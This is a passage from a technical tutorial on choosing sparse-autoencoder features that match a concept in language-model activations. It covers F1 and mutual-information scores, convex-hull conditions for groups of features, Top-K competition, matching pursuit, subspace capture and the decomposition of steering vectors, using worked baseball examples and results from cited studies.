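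Liu and colleagues ran four selection rules on the same tasks. Besides mean difference, they used frequency difference as in SAIF, features that rank highly by both, and mutual information as in SpARE. The numbers are the percentages of cases in which steering had the intended effect:

| Selection rule | Knowledge conflicts, Llama-2-7B | Sentiment, Llama-2-7B | Sentiment, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
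| Mean difference | 68.5 | 59.7 | 46.9 |
| Frequency difference | 68.9 | 47.4 | 47.6 |
| Both differences | 70.0 | 45.1 | 50.0 |
| Mutual information | 69.7 | 65.6 | 44.4 |

On knowledge conflicts, the rules can't be told apart, because each result has a standard deviation of about three points. On sentiment with Llama, they are up to 20 points apart, with standard deviations of about one point. On sentiment with Gemma, their ranking is exactly reversed. A steering result on one model is therefore weak evidence for using the same score on another.

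## When can one feature match a concept, and when are several needed?

The scores above rank features one at a time, and even the highest-scoring feature may match the concept poorly. If the best baseball feature also fires on cricket, one can look for a different SAE or combine the feature with others that don't fire on cricket. Whether any single feature could have worked depends on where baseball lies in activation space. Zhang and colleagues worked out when a single feature can work by treating a concept as a set of inputs, so matching a feature to a concept means comparing two sets.

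### Comparing the two sets

Let $R$ be the set of activation vectors that count as baseball, and $N_i$ the activation region of feature $i$. Zhang and colleagues count a feature group $M$ as firing only where all its members fire, so its region is the overlap of theirs:

$$\theta_M = \bigcap_{i \in M} N_i$$

A group can go wrong by firing outside $R$ or by staying silent inside it. Its error is the total size of these two parts, which together make up the symmetric difference of the sets:

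$$e = \text{size}(\theta_M \setminus R) + \text{size}(R \setminus \theta_M)$$

Detection only requires the second term to be zero. Separation requires both terms to be zero on the data, so its measure of size is the share of the data, $\mu$. Approximation uses a different measure, $\nu$, which covers the whole activation space, including regions where no text has produced activations yet.

In the dataset with 50 baseball texts and 950 others, each text has a size of 0.001. Feature C misses 15 baseball texts and fires on 19 others, so its separation error is 0.034. The error is 0.035 for A and 0.192 for B. A feature that never fires has an error of only 0.050 and would beat B. F1 avoids this problem because it divides the error by the combined size of the two sets:

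$$F_1 = 1 - \frac{e}{\mu(R) + \mu(\theta_M)}$$

A feature that never fires then scores zero. Zhang and colleagues report F1 for most of their experiments.

The approximation error is harder to determine, since nobody knows which empty parts of activation space belong to baseball. If $R$ contained only the known baseball texts and $\nu$ were spread smoothly over the space, those texts would have zero measure, and a feature that never fires would have zero error. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing the data with artificial points from the empty regions. If the data make up half of the mixture, the separation error is at most twice the approximation error, so a group of features that scores well on the mixture also does reasonably well on the data.

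### One flat boundary or several

In a two-dimensional activation space, baseball texts might occupy a patch in the middle, with cricket above, softball to the right, rounders below and tennis to the left. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature fires on everything on one side of a straight line. Any line with all of baseball on one side also has some other sport on that side, so no single feature can separate baseball from the other four.

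Four features together can pick out baseball when its neighbours, cricket, softball, rounders and tennis, surround it on four sides. Each feature has a boundary between baseball and one neighbour, and fires on baseball's side of it. All four fire together only in the box around baseball that these boundaries form. No single feature represents baseball. The feature that excludes cricket, for example, fires on softball, rounders and tennis as well as baseball, so it would rank low on any score of how well a single feature separates baseball from the other sports.

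The general conditions use the convex hull, written $\text{Conv}$. On paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points of a set. Let $D$ be the rest of the data. A single ReLU feature that separates $R$ from $D$ can exist if and only if the two hulls are disjoint:

$$\text{Conv}(R) \cap \overline{\text{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing$$

For a group of features, only the concept needs a hull:

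$$\text{Conv}(R) \cap \overline{D} = \varnothing$$

The bar means that a set's boundary points are included. In the picture, the hull of the four other sports covers the baseball patch, so the first condition fails. The hull of baseball contains no other sport, so the second condition holds.

The proofs use the fact that if two points lie on the same side of a flat boundary, so does every point between them. A feature that fires on all of $R$ therefore fires on all of $\text{Conv}(R)$, and a feature that doesn't fire anywhere on $D$ doesn't fire anywhere on $\text{Conv}(D)$. If the hulls overlap, no single feature can do both, because it would have to fire and not fire at the same point. In a group, every member fires on all of $\text{Conv}(R)$, so the group does too, including on any cricket text that lies there. If no cricket text lies there, a flat boundary can separate each point of $D$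 from $\text{Conv}(R)$, and Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite number of these boundaries is enough for all of $D$.

Suppose instead that baseball forms two patches with cricket between them. A rubber band around baseball now encloses cricket too, so no set of features that must all fire can cover all of baseball and exclude cricket. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) includes periodic concepts such as weekdays among its examples of concepts with non-flat boundaries. If the seven days sit on a ring, though, one straight cut isolates Monday. The broader concept "day of the week" is harder to isolate if something else lies inside the ring.

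Both theorems assume that features can be placed freely in activation space. An SAE is trained without the labels, so it may not learn a feature near the required boundary. The theorems' conditions are also easy to meet with little data. Activation vectors in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 entries, and in a space that large some flat boundary can split 1,000 texts in any way, even according to random labels, barring unlucky coincidences in the texts' positions. Knowing that a separating feature could exist for 1,000 labelled texts therefore gives us almost no information about how the model represents baseball.

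There are also far more groups of features than single features. If each concept needs its own feature, an SAE with 16,384 features can separate at most 16,384 concepts, but it has about 134 million groups of one or two features. Most of these groups will be useless because their members rarely fire together or always do.

### How many boundaries a close fit takes

A group of features can separate a concept even if the group's region extends into empty space, but to fit the concept closely, the region has to follow its outline. Flat boundaries can only approximate a curved outline. Zhang and colleagues prove that a group of ReLU features can approximate a concept to any accuracy if and only if the concept is convex (it fills its own hull), ignoring any part of size zero.

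Suppose baseball fills a disc of radius 1, and $m$ evenly spaced straight boundaries each touch its edge. They enclose a regular polygon with area $m\tan(\pi/m)$. The disc has area $\pi$, so the excess area is

$$m\tan(\pi/m) - \pi \approx \frac{\pi^3}{3m^2}$$

The excess is about 0.86 for four boundaries, 0.17 for eight and 0.04 for sixteen. Once there are more than a few boundaries, doubling their number cuts it to about a quarter.

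For a concept that lies in a flat subspace with $r$ dimensions, where $r$ is at least 2, the corresponding bound is

$$e_{\text{app}} \le \nu(R \,\Delta\, K) + A\,m^{-2/(r-1)}$$

Here $K$ is a smooth convex shape used in place of $R$, and $A$ is a constant that depends on that shape and on $\nu$. In two dimensions the exponent is −2, as with the disc. The first term doesn't shrink as $m$ grows, so if the region for baseball is crescent-shaped, some error remains even with the best convex shape.

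The second term shrinks much more slowly in higher dimensions. Halving it takes about 1.4 times as many boundaries in two dimensions, 11 times as many in eight and 181 times as many in sixteen. So flat boundaries probably can't closely fit a concept that varies in many independent ways, whichever SAE is used.

Zhang and colleagues checked the rate on artificial clusters in 4, 8 and 16 dimensions. Boundaries they placed by formula matched or beat that rate. On overlapping clusters, these boundaries reached an error of 0.0142, the lowest possible for any convex region. The best trained ReLU SAE reached 0.0235 and stopped improving after three or four features. This gap comes from training, since better boundaries existed.

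Overlap with other concepts can also make a concept harder to match. When the scoring included points from empty space, the best ReLU feature for a cluster that overlapped one other had an F1 of 0.71, and a group of four features reached 0.93. For a cluster that overlapped three others, the best feature had an F1 of 0.28, and a group of five reached only 0.63.

### Intersecting the features with the highest F1

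To build groups from trained SAEs, Zhang and colleagues rank all features by their F1 for the concept, take the top $N$, and count the group as firing when all $N$ fire. They repeat this for different values of $N$ and keep the one with the best score. They tried it on artificial clusters, on photographs from Imagenette (a set of ten easily told-apart classes) and on sentences from Yelp reviews labelled with the review's star rating. These are some of the results for ReLU SAEs:

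| Concept | Best single feature, F1 | Best group, F1 | Features in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial cluster surrounded by others | 0.405 | 0.887 | 7 |
| Imagenette, tench (a fish) | 0.446 | 0.768 | 5 |
| Yelp, 1-star sentences | 0.541 | 0.590 | 3 |

As the theorem predicts, several features bound the surrounded cluster from different sides, though none is selective for it on its own. The figure comes from the best of ten training runs, and Zhang and colleagues found that F1 can vary substantially between runs.

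When a concept needs several features in one SAE, its geometry may not be the reason, and another SAE may have a single good feature for it. Zhang and colleagues picked tench as the easiest Imagenette class because a single flat boundary, fitted with labels, separates it from the other nine almost without error. One ReLU feature could therefore have been enough, but the SAE had no feature close to that boundary and needed five. In some SAEs, one feature matched an easy artificial cluster perfectly, while in another the best feature scored 0.475 and three together scored 0.996.

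The Yelp gain is small, which may be partly due to the labels. Each sentence inherits the rating of its whole review, so a neutral remark about parking is labeled 1-star if it appears in a 1-star review, and no group of features can correct that label.

Ranking features individually by F1 ignores how well they work together. Feature B, the sport feature, fires on 48 of the 50 baseball texts and 190 others. Suppose another feature fires on anything American, including 47 of the baseball texts and 400 others, only 10 of which are about sport. Its F1 is 0.19, so it would rank low. But if both features fire on 45 of the baseball texts, requiring both to fire gives 45 correct firings and 10 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.86. A second sport feature with the same false alarms as B would rank higher than the American feature, but combining it with B would not remove any false alarms.

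Forward selection would find the American feature, because it starts with the best feature and keeps adding whichever one most improves the group. But Zhang and colleagues found that simple ranking worked well in practice. On small artificial problems, where they could try every possible group, ranking by F1 came very close to the best possible score but used more features. On the photographs and reviews, ranking needed the fewest features of all the methods they tried with ReLU SAEs. With Top-K SAEs, it usually gave the highest F1, while sparse logistic regression produced smaller groups.

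### Why a single Top-K feature can do the work of several

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 concepts from Imagenette and Yelp. With ReLU autoencoders, 13 of the concepts got their best score from a group of features. But across both ReLU and Top-K autoencoders, 12 of the 15 got their best score from a single Top-K feature.

One explanation is that competition between features adds boundaries to the region where each one fires. Suppose activation space is a line with position $x$, an SAE keeps only the highest score, and three features have the scores 1, $x$ and $-x$. The first feature has the same score everywhere, but it fires only between −1 and 1 because one of the others scores higher outside that interval. With ReLU, the first feature would fire everywhere, and it would take two features to mark off the same interval. In the same way, a Top-K baseball feature may not fire on cricket because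 the cricket features score higher there.

The convex hull conditions don't apply to Top-K features, whose regions can have holes. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which an SAE keeps the two highest of the scores 1, $x + 2$ and $2 - x$. The feature with score 1 fires when $x$ is below −1 or above 1 but not in between, and no intersection of ReLU regions has that shape.

Competition between features can also do harm. If the scores stay fixed, switching from ReLU to Top-K reduces the error each time a competitor displaces a false alarm, but increases it each time a competitor keeps the feature from firing on a baseball text. And because only $K$ features can fire on any input, the members of a group larger than $K$ can never all fire together.

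Hindupur and colleagues found less benefit from Top-K in a toy experiment with clusters of points on a plane. One cluster was easy to separate from the rest with a straight line, and another was not. Single ReLU and JumpReLU features reached an F1 of 1 on the easy cluster but at most 0.5 on the hard one. Top-K features were mediocre on both. They also designed an encoder, SpaDE, in which each feature responds to inputs close to a learned point instead of to everything beyond a flat boundary. SpaDE's best features scored 1 on both clusters, and on Imagenette they matched tench and a few other classes perfectly. This suggests that concepts need several features partly because the usual encoders are limited.

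A single Top-K feature with a high F1 is convenient, but where it fires depends on the other features' pre-activations as well as its own encoder row. A feature with the same encoder row in another SAE could therefore fire on quite different inputs.

### How sparsity changes the best group size

L0 has a strong effect on how many features are worth joining. Suppose 5% of texts are about baseball, and an SAE has several equally good features that make their mistakes independently. This table gives the F1 of a group in which all members must fire:

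| Features in the group | Sparse: recall 0.60, false alarms 0.01 | Medium: recall 0.90, false alarms 0.10 | Dense: recall 0.98, false alarms 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

Each added feature removes false alarms but also loses some baseball texts. Sparse features have few false alarms to remove, so adding more features only hurts, while dense features have so many that it takes nine features to reduce them to an acceptable level. Real features share many of their mistakes, so each added feature removes fewer false alarms and loses fewer baseball texts than it would if their mistakes were independent.

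Zhang and colleagues saw the same three patterns as they added features. F1 typically fell in sparse SAEs, rose and then fell at intermediate sparsity, and rose more slowly in dense SAEs. Among SAEs of the same width, the rank correlation between L0 and the best group size averaged between 0.76 and 0.82.

Width had a weaker effect. At a similar L0, wider ReLU SAEs tended to need fewer features, with a rank correlation of −0.68 on Imagenette and −0.40 on Yelp. The Yelp figure varied greatly between cases. For Top-K SAEs, width explained almost none of the variation in group size. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking at L0 as a share of all features when comparing ReLU SAEs of different widths.

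Most published SAEs for language models are sparse by this standard. Those in *Gemma Scope 2*, for example, have at least about 16,000 features and a target L0 of at most 150. If the pattern holds for these SAEs, requiring many features to fire together will usually miss too much of the concept, so it makes sense to start with groups of one to three.

### Inputs and concepts that the SAE never saw

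A group of features selected on known texts may also fire on something new. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding artificial points from outside all the known concepts, both when selecting features and when scoring them. When these made up 20% of the points, only about 1% of them fell inside the selected regions on a dataset of artificial clusters, 2.2% on Imagenette and 0.6% on Yelp.

Keeping artificial points out of the regions raised the error on the real data for two of the three datasets. When artificial points made up 80% of the data used to select features, instead of none, the error rose from 0.024 to 0.043 on the artificial clusters. On Imagenette, it rose from 0.041 to 0.066 with ReLU and from 0.019 to 0.049 with Top-K. It hardly changed on Yelp. Including artificial points when selecting features didn't make the regions fit the known concepts any better.

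The artificial points for Imagenette and Yelp lay in random directions, and almost nothing in a real dataset resembles them. New texts about softball would lie much closer to the texts about baseball and would be harder to exclude, so the low false-alarm rates are probably a best case.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues left all tench photographs out of the SAE's training and then used labelled tench photographs to select features. With tench in the training data, a single Top-K feature reached an F1 of 0.98. Without tench, the best group of Top-K features reached 0.80. For ReLU, the score dropped from 0.87 to 0.74 (precision 0.94, recall 0.61). The other nine classes were hardly affected.

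Together, features that the SAE had learned from other classes could pick out about 60% of the tench photographs with few false alarms. Tench is the easiest of the ten classes to separate, so this may work less well for other concepts. Still, a group of features that detects baseball with high precision doesn't prove that the SAE learned baseball as a concept, and it may miss whole kinds of baseball text.

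### All, any or a weighted sum

So far, a group has fired only when all its members do. A group can also fire when any member does, which suits a concept that the SAE has split among narrower features. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes feature splitting with a simple model. In this model, several child features share the decoder direction of a broader parent, and each fires on a separate part of the inputs on which the parent fires. The children's contributions add up to exactly the parent's contribution. No two children fire together, so a group that required all of them to fire would never fire.

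Compare the sport and American features with three features for different baseball clubs. Each club feature fires on 15 baseball texts, no two on the same one, and on nothing else:

| Group | All must fire: precision | All must fire: recall | Any may fire: precision | Any may fire: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport, American | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Three club features | none (never fires) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

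Requiring all the features to fire never raises recall but usually raises precision, so it suits features that are broader than the concept. Requiring only one of them to fire never lowers recall, but it reduces precision if the features have many separate false alarms, so it suits features that are narrower than the concept.

Requiring several features to fire together can miss too many of a concept's tokens, even when each feature is good on its own. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example with five positive tokens. One feature fires on all five, and two others each miss a different one. All three fire together on only three tokens, whereas one of them alone fires on four with no false alarms. The same happened with spelling concepts in Gemma-2-2B, where, for most letters, the features that each fired on at least 70% of the letter's tokens all fired together on less than 70% of them.

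Groups of the "any" kind need a strict rule for adding features, because each new feature adds its own false positives. For the same spelling concepts, Zhang and colleagues started with the feature whose encoder row best matched a probe for the letter. They then added up to ten more features, but only those that each raised the whole group's F1 by more than 0.03.

A group of ReLU features that must all fire can enclose a concept surrounded by others. If only one needs to fire, the group can cover a concept that surrounds something else, such as the two baseball patches with cricket in the middle, provided that no baseball lies inside the convex hull of the other data. If baseball forms two patches in a crowd of other sports, one can enclose each patch with its own group and accept a text when all the features in either group fire.

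A weighted sum is more flexible than both rules. It adds up the feature values, each with its own weight, and compares the result with a threshold:

$$\beta_1 f_1(\mathbf{x}) + \dots + \beta_k f_k(\mathbf{x}) > c$$

If each of the $k$ features has a weight of 1 and a value of 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't, their weighted sum is the number of features that fire. A threshold of 0.5 then requires at least one feature to fire, and a threshold of $k - 0.5$ requires all of them. Thresholds in between require at least two, at least three, and so on. Raising the threshold makes the group fire less often, which can lower recall but never raise it, and normally raises precision.

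A weighted combination can also give a feature a negative weight, counting it as evidence against baseball, which neither of the simpler rules can do. The sport feature fires on 48 baseball texts and 190 others. Suppose a feature for other sports also fires on two of those baseball texts and 170 of the others. If we accept a text only when the sport feature fires and the other feature doesn't, 46 baseball texts and 20 false alarms remain, and F1 rises from 0.33 to 0.79.

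Researchers usually fit such weights by sparse probing, which trains a linear probe on only $k$ features. In *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) choose the $k$ features whose mean activations differ most between positive and negative examples. They try one, two and five features but focus on one because a single feature is easiest to interpret. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) also uses sparse probing, testing its language-model features on 113 yes-or-no tasks with the best one or five features.

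In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured how much the extra features help in an SAE with about 65,000 features for Gemma-2-2B. On the five datasets in the original SAEBench test, average accuracy was 72.2% with one feature and 85.2% with five. On the collection of 113 datasets, it rose only from 76.3% to 80.0%. Both gains are much larger than the standard deviation across repeated runs, which was below one point, but their size depends heavily on the concepts. The two tests also fit their probes differently, which may account for some of the difference between the gains.

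One reason for such gains is that a human concept may combine several of the model's concepts. For example, Chanin suggests that a model might represent a letter of the alphabet as "capital L or lowercase L". To see how this affects sparse probing, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known underlying features. Some probing tasks involved detecting a single underlying feature, while others involved detecting a combination, such as "the first and the second, or the third".

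For the combinations, probe accuracy was a better guide to how well an SAE had recovered the underlying features when the probe used more of the SAE's features. The rank correlation rose from 0.48 with one feature to 0.68 with four and 0.87 with sixteen. For single underlying features, it rose from 0.70 with one feature to 0.76 with four, then fell to 0.49 with sixteen because nearly every SAE scored above 99%. A probe that uses many features can thus hide the difference between an SAE with one excellent feature for a concept and an SAE in which the probe has to combine several. To find features that represent baseball, it makes sense to start with one and add another only if it clearly improves the score on held-out texts.

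## How are features chosen by rebuilding the concept's activations?

The scores and groups described so far depend on when features fire. But an SAE is trained to rebuild activations by adding up decoder directions, so one can also look for the features whose directions add up to a representation of baseball. The target to rebuild is either one vector that stands for the concept or all the activations that the concept produces.

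### Choosing a target

The usual single vector is the mean difference, which is the average activation over positive examples minus the average over negative ones:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_+ - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_-$$

Researchers call this vector a steering vector when they add it to a model's activations to push its output towards the concept. A probe's weights can also serve as the target, but they are trained to detect the concept, so there is no reason a few decoder directions should add up to them.

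The task is to find a group $S$ of at most $k$ features, with a weight $\beta_i$ for each, whose weighted directions come closest to the target:

$$\min_{S,\,\beta}\; \Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{with } |S| \le k$$

Some methods allow only non-negative weights, because an SAE never gives a feature a negative value. The usual measure of fit is the share of the target's squared length that the group explains, which is 1 minus the ratio of the error to $\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2$.

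The target mean difference is estimated from a sample of texts, so it contains noise. Suppose the activations of single texts vary around their class average with a total variance of 100, and the true mean difference has a squared length of 5. With 50 baseball texts and 950 others, sampling error adds about 2.1 to the squared length, so about 30% of the measured vector's squared length is noise. Features that raise the fit far beyond 70% would mostly be rebuilding that noise. One can check for this by recomputing the mean difference from held-out texts and measuring the fit there.

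If the target is a whole set of activations $\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_N$, the features are the same for all of them but the weights can change from one to the next:

$$\min_{|S| \le k}\; \sum_{j=1}^{N} \min_{\beta_j} \Big\lVert \mathbf{x}_j - \sum_{i \in S} \beta_{ij}\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) uses this objective to choose concepts that together describe a collection of images. The candidate concepts come from an SAE, but their directions are embeddings of their text descriptions instead of decoder directions. The method adds whichever concept reduces the error most and skips any whose direction is already a combination of the chosen ones. A classifier that used only the rebuilt embeddings was nearly as accurate as a linear probe on the full embeddings, averaging 87.0% against 87.4% on 11 image tasks.

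It is easier to find features that rebuild a dataset's activations than features that isolate one concept, because an activation from a baseball text also represents grammar, the current word and much else. The features that rebuild it best may represent those things instead of baseball. Subtracting the average over baseball texts removes much of this, but it also removes whatever all baseball texts share, which may include baseball itself. The mean difference is therefore a better target for a yes-or-no concept. Rebuilding all the activations after subtracting their average suits a concept with many values, such as the days of the week, because the goal is to represent the differences between values.

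### Matching pursuit

An SAE with 16,384 features has about 730 billion groups of three, too many to try. The standard shortcut, matching pursuit, adds one feature at a time. If every decoder direction has length 1, it works as follows:

1. Start with the whole target as the residual, the part still to be explained: $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{v}$.
2. Compute $\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$ for every feature and pick the one with the largest absolute value, or the largest positive value if weights can't be negative.
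3. Give that feature the weight $\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$ and subtract $(\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$ from the residual.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop after $k$ features or when the residual is small enough.

Each round lowers the squared error by $(\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)^2$, so step 2 always makes the largest immediate improvement. The residual is then perpendicular to the direction just used. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which builds matching pursuit into an SAE's encoder, restates a classical proof that the process converges to the closest point the directions can reach.

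Most SAEs have many more directions than dimensions, so they can rebuild any vector exactly if one uses enough features. A good fit therefore means little without the number of features it took. Random directions give a rough baseline. If the 16,384 directions of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B were random, the best one would have a cosine of only about 0.08 with a given vector and explain less than 1% of it. The best twenty would explain roughly a tenth. Real SAE directions aren't random, so it is safer to run the same procedure on other vectors of a similar kind and compare the fits.

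Plain matching pursuit never revises a weight, whereas orthogonal matching pursuit refits the weights of all the chosen features by least squares after each addition. Gradient pursuit saves time by moving the weights part of the way towards the least-squares fit instead of solving for it.

All three methods use only the decoder, so they can pick features that the SAE's encoder leaves inactive. This is why *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that an SAE's error keeps falling as matching pursuit takes more steps, while a ReLU SAE's error levels off once it has used every feature its encoder activates.

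### When the best first feature is the wrong one

Suppose activation space has three dimensions and the target for baseball is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The SAE has a feature for bats and balls with direction (1, 0, 0), a feature for American leagues with direction (0, 1, 0), and a feature for ballparks with direction (0.57, 0.76, 0.312). The third coordinate represents buildings and is zero in the target.

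The ballpark feature has a cosine of 0.95 with the target, against 0.8 for leagues and 0.6 for bats and balls, so matching pursuit picks it first. These are the best fits that different groups can reach:

| Group | Share of the target explained |
|---|---|
| Ballparks | 90% |
| Ballparks, bats and balls | 91% |
| Ballparks, leagues | 92% |
| Bats and balls, leagues | 100% |

With two features allowed, the right pair is the bats-and-balls feature and the leagues feature, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The greedy method can't reach this pair because it has already selected ballparks. Refitting the weights doesn't help, since the 92% already assumes the best possible weights, 0.81 for ballparks and 0.18 for leagues. Whatever the weights, the ballparks feature adds buildings, which neither of the other features can remove.

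At the third step, orthogonal matching pursuit adds bats and balls, refits, and finds the exact solution, in which ballparks has a weight of zero. Plain matching pursuit still leaves 9% of the target unexplained at that point, and it stays at 9% if it can't use negative weights. Running orthogonal matching pursuit for a few more steps than needed, dropping any feature whose weight is near zero, and refitting is therefore worthwhile. For a single feature, though, ballparks is the best choice by this criterion.

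The greedy method goes wrong here because the directions overlap. Bhalla and colleagues draw on a classical guarantee that limits the overlap. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine between any two decoder directions. If the target is an exact combination of $k$ directions, orthogonal matching pursuit is certain to find them when

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

The guarantee requires $\mu$ to be below 0.33 for two features, and in the example it is 0.76. For five features the limit is 0.11. Even random directions would exceed that, because among 16,384 of them in 2,304 dimensions the closest pair would have a cosine of about 0.12. Matching pursuit often succeeds where the guarantee doesn't apply, but for groups of more than a few features nothing rules out a mistake like the one with ballparks.

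### Concepts spread along a curve

For a concept with many values, Bhalla and colleagues define what a good group of features would look like. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the curve or surface on which the concept's activations lie, and $k_{\mathcal{M}}$ the dimension of the flat space that contains it. A ring, for example, has one degree of freedom but needs a plane, so its $k_{\mathcal{M}}$ is 2. An SAE captures the concept with precision $\varepsilon$ if some fixed group $S$ of at most $k_{\mathcal{M}}$ features satisfies

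$$\Big\lVert \mathbf{x} - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{x} \text{ in } \mathcal{M}$$

This subspace capture is stricter than the objectives above because the same few features must work for every value of the concept, and their weights must be the values $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ that the encoder produces.

Bhalla and colleagues tested it on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B with five types of SAE: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, Top-K, BatchTopK and Matryoshka (which learns nested groups of features, from coarse to fine). Most of the SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 features, and the main analysis kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in general text. The concepts came from short templates in which little besides the concept varies, such as "They are 34 years old" with every age from 1 to 99.

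A greedy search chose the features for each concept. At each step, it took the decoder direction that explained the most remaining variance and removed that direction's contribution. To score a group of features, the activations were encoded as usual, all other features were set to zero, and the result was decoded. The score was the share of the variance that this reconstruction kept. It rose as features were added but levelled off only when the group had well more features than the concept has dimensions, so none of the SAEs had a compact group that rebuilt the concept's activations well.

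Two details of the test make this result look somewhat worse than it is. First, feature values can't be negative, and two directions with non-negative weights reach only a wedge of a plane, so a ring around the plane's centre takes at least three. Second, the procedure chooses features by their directions but scores them by their activations, so a feature that points the right way but doesn't fire on the concept takes up a place and contributes nothing. Still, neither detail seems enough to explain a plateau so far beyond the concept's dimension.

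When capture fails, the concept is split across features, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. In the cleanest form, each feature covers its own stretch of the curve with little overlap, so the days of the week might get one feature each. In a messier form, called dilution, several redundant features fire at every point, the set changes gradually along the curve, and no small group accounts for the whole curve. The SAEs for Llama mostly showed dilution.

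For example, Bhalla and colleagues plotted the ten most important features against the year in the prompt, for 199 years. In most SAEs, some features responded to the last digit and so fired every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Representing 1987 requires a feature of each kind, and neither is selective for 1987. For the days of the week, by contrast, features in the same SAEs were selective for individual days. The type of SAE influenced the boundaries between the days' features, with Top-K SAEs dividing the space by angle and L1 SAEs dividing it along straight lines.

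The features a selection criterion can find depend on which of these states the SAE is in. If two or three features capture the ring of weekdays, they all fire on every day and only their values change. Separation scores based only on firing would rank them last for "Monday", although their values together identify Monday exactly. Selecting by reconstruction would pick them at once. If each day has its own feature, the Monday feature is easy to find with a separation score, and "day of the week" takes a group of all seven features, any of which may fire. Under dilution, each added feature improves the fit a little, so there is no natural place to stop adding more.

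An SAE's sparsity affects how well its features capture a concept. Bhalla and colleagues also built artificial activations by adding up four shapes at a time from a collection of 48 circles, spheres, spirals and so on, and trained Top-K SAEs on them. The SAEs captured the shapes best when $K$ was near 4. With smaller values, unrelated shapes shared features, and with larger ones, many redundant features fired for the same shape. Nobody knows how many concepts are active at once in a language model, so the result doesn't determine which published SAE to use, but it suggests trying SAEs with different values of L0 before concluding that a concept has no compact group of features.

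### Finding the other members of a group

Someone who has found one feature for the days of the week may not find the rest by looking for similar decoder directions. Bhalla and colleagues explain that features that capture a plane together may be perpendicular to each other, like the axes of a graph. Features that tile a curve don't need similar directions either, even when they cover neighbouring stretches.

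They looked instead at which features fire together, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Set $s_i$ to +1 if feature $i$ fires and to −1 if it doesn't. The model gives each pattern of firing the probability

$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i s_i \Big[h_i + \sum_{j>i} J_{ij}\,s_j\Big]\Big)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if features $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after controlling for all the other features. A feature that fires on nearly everything therefore gets a large $h_i$ and weak couplings, whereas counting shared firings would link it to every other feature.

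The signs of the couplings also show how the SAE represents the concept. They are positive within a group that captures it, negative within a group that gives each value its own feature, and mixed under dilution. Strong negative couplings are as useful as positive ones for finding the concept's features, because features for Monday and Tuesday belong to the same concept even if they never fire together.

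Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine features, the top three each for colours, days and temperature. The couplings and the conditional probability of firing together separated the three groups most clearly. Decoder cosine similarity and the correlation between activation values separated them less clearly. The test was small, and its features had been selected using labels. Without labels, the couplings in one BatchTopK SAE still recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, along with an unexpected group for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues still regard the method as an unreliable workaround, because many features respond to several things, which blurs the groups.

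The individual features in a group found this way probably won't each have a match in another SAE. Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different types and found that their decoder directions matched poorly. The features' activations on a given concept still matched well, so the SAEs had preserved the same shape but divided it differently among their features.

### Breaking steering vectors into features

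Researchers have put the most effort into rebuilding steering vectors, partly because a list of features might explain what such a vector does. The obvious method is to feed the vector to the SAE's encoder and see which features fire. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) reports an early attempt on GPT-2 XL, with mixed success. A single feature improved on the steering vector for anger, but the vector for weddings was only partly interpretable.

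Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, explain why encoding a steering vector directly with an SAE gives misleading results. They took a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, from layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and encoded it with an SAE of 16,384 features. The two strongest features had values of 95 and 36. When they encoded a vector of zeros, the same two features were strongest, with values of 89 and 36. The steering vector is so short compared with a normal activation that the encoder's offsets almost entirely determine the feature values.

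Making the vector longer doesn't solve the problem. Normal activations contain a large component that is present regardless of the text, and the encoder's offsets exist partly to cancel it. The strongest feature, for example, has an offset of 86 because ordinary activations point strongly away from it. Subtracting one average from another removes the shared component, so the offset has nothing to cancel and makes the feature fire on its own, however long the vector is.

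Matching pursuit avoids this because it doesn't use the encoder. But Mayne and colleagues raise another objection, which applies to any method restricted to non-negative weights. A mean difference points towards features that are more active on the positive examples and away from features that are more active on the negative ones, which calls for negative weights. Of the features that fired on any of the corrigibility prompts, 51% fired more strongly on the negative prompts. For each of seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, between 44 and 58 of the 100 features with the largest differences were more active on the negative examples.

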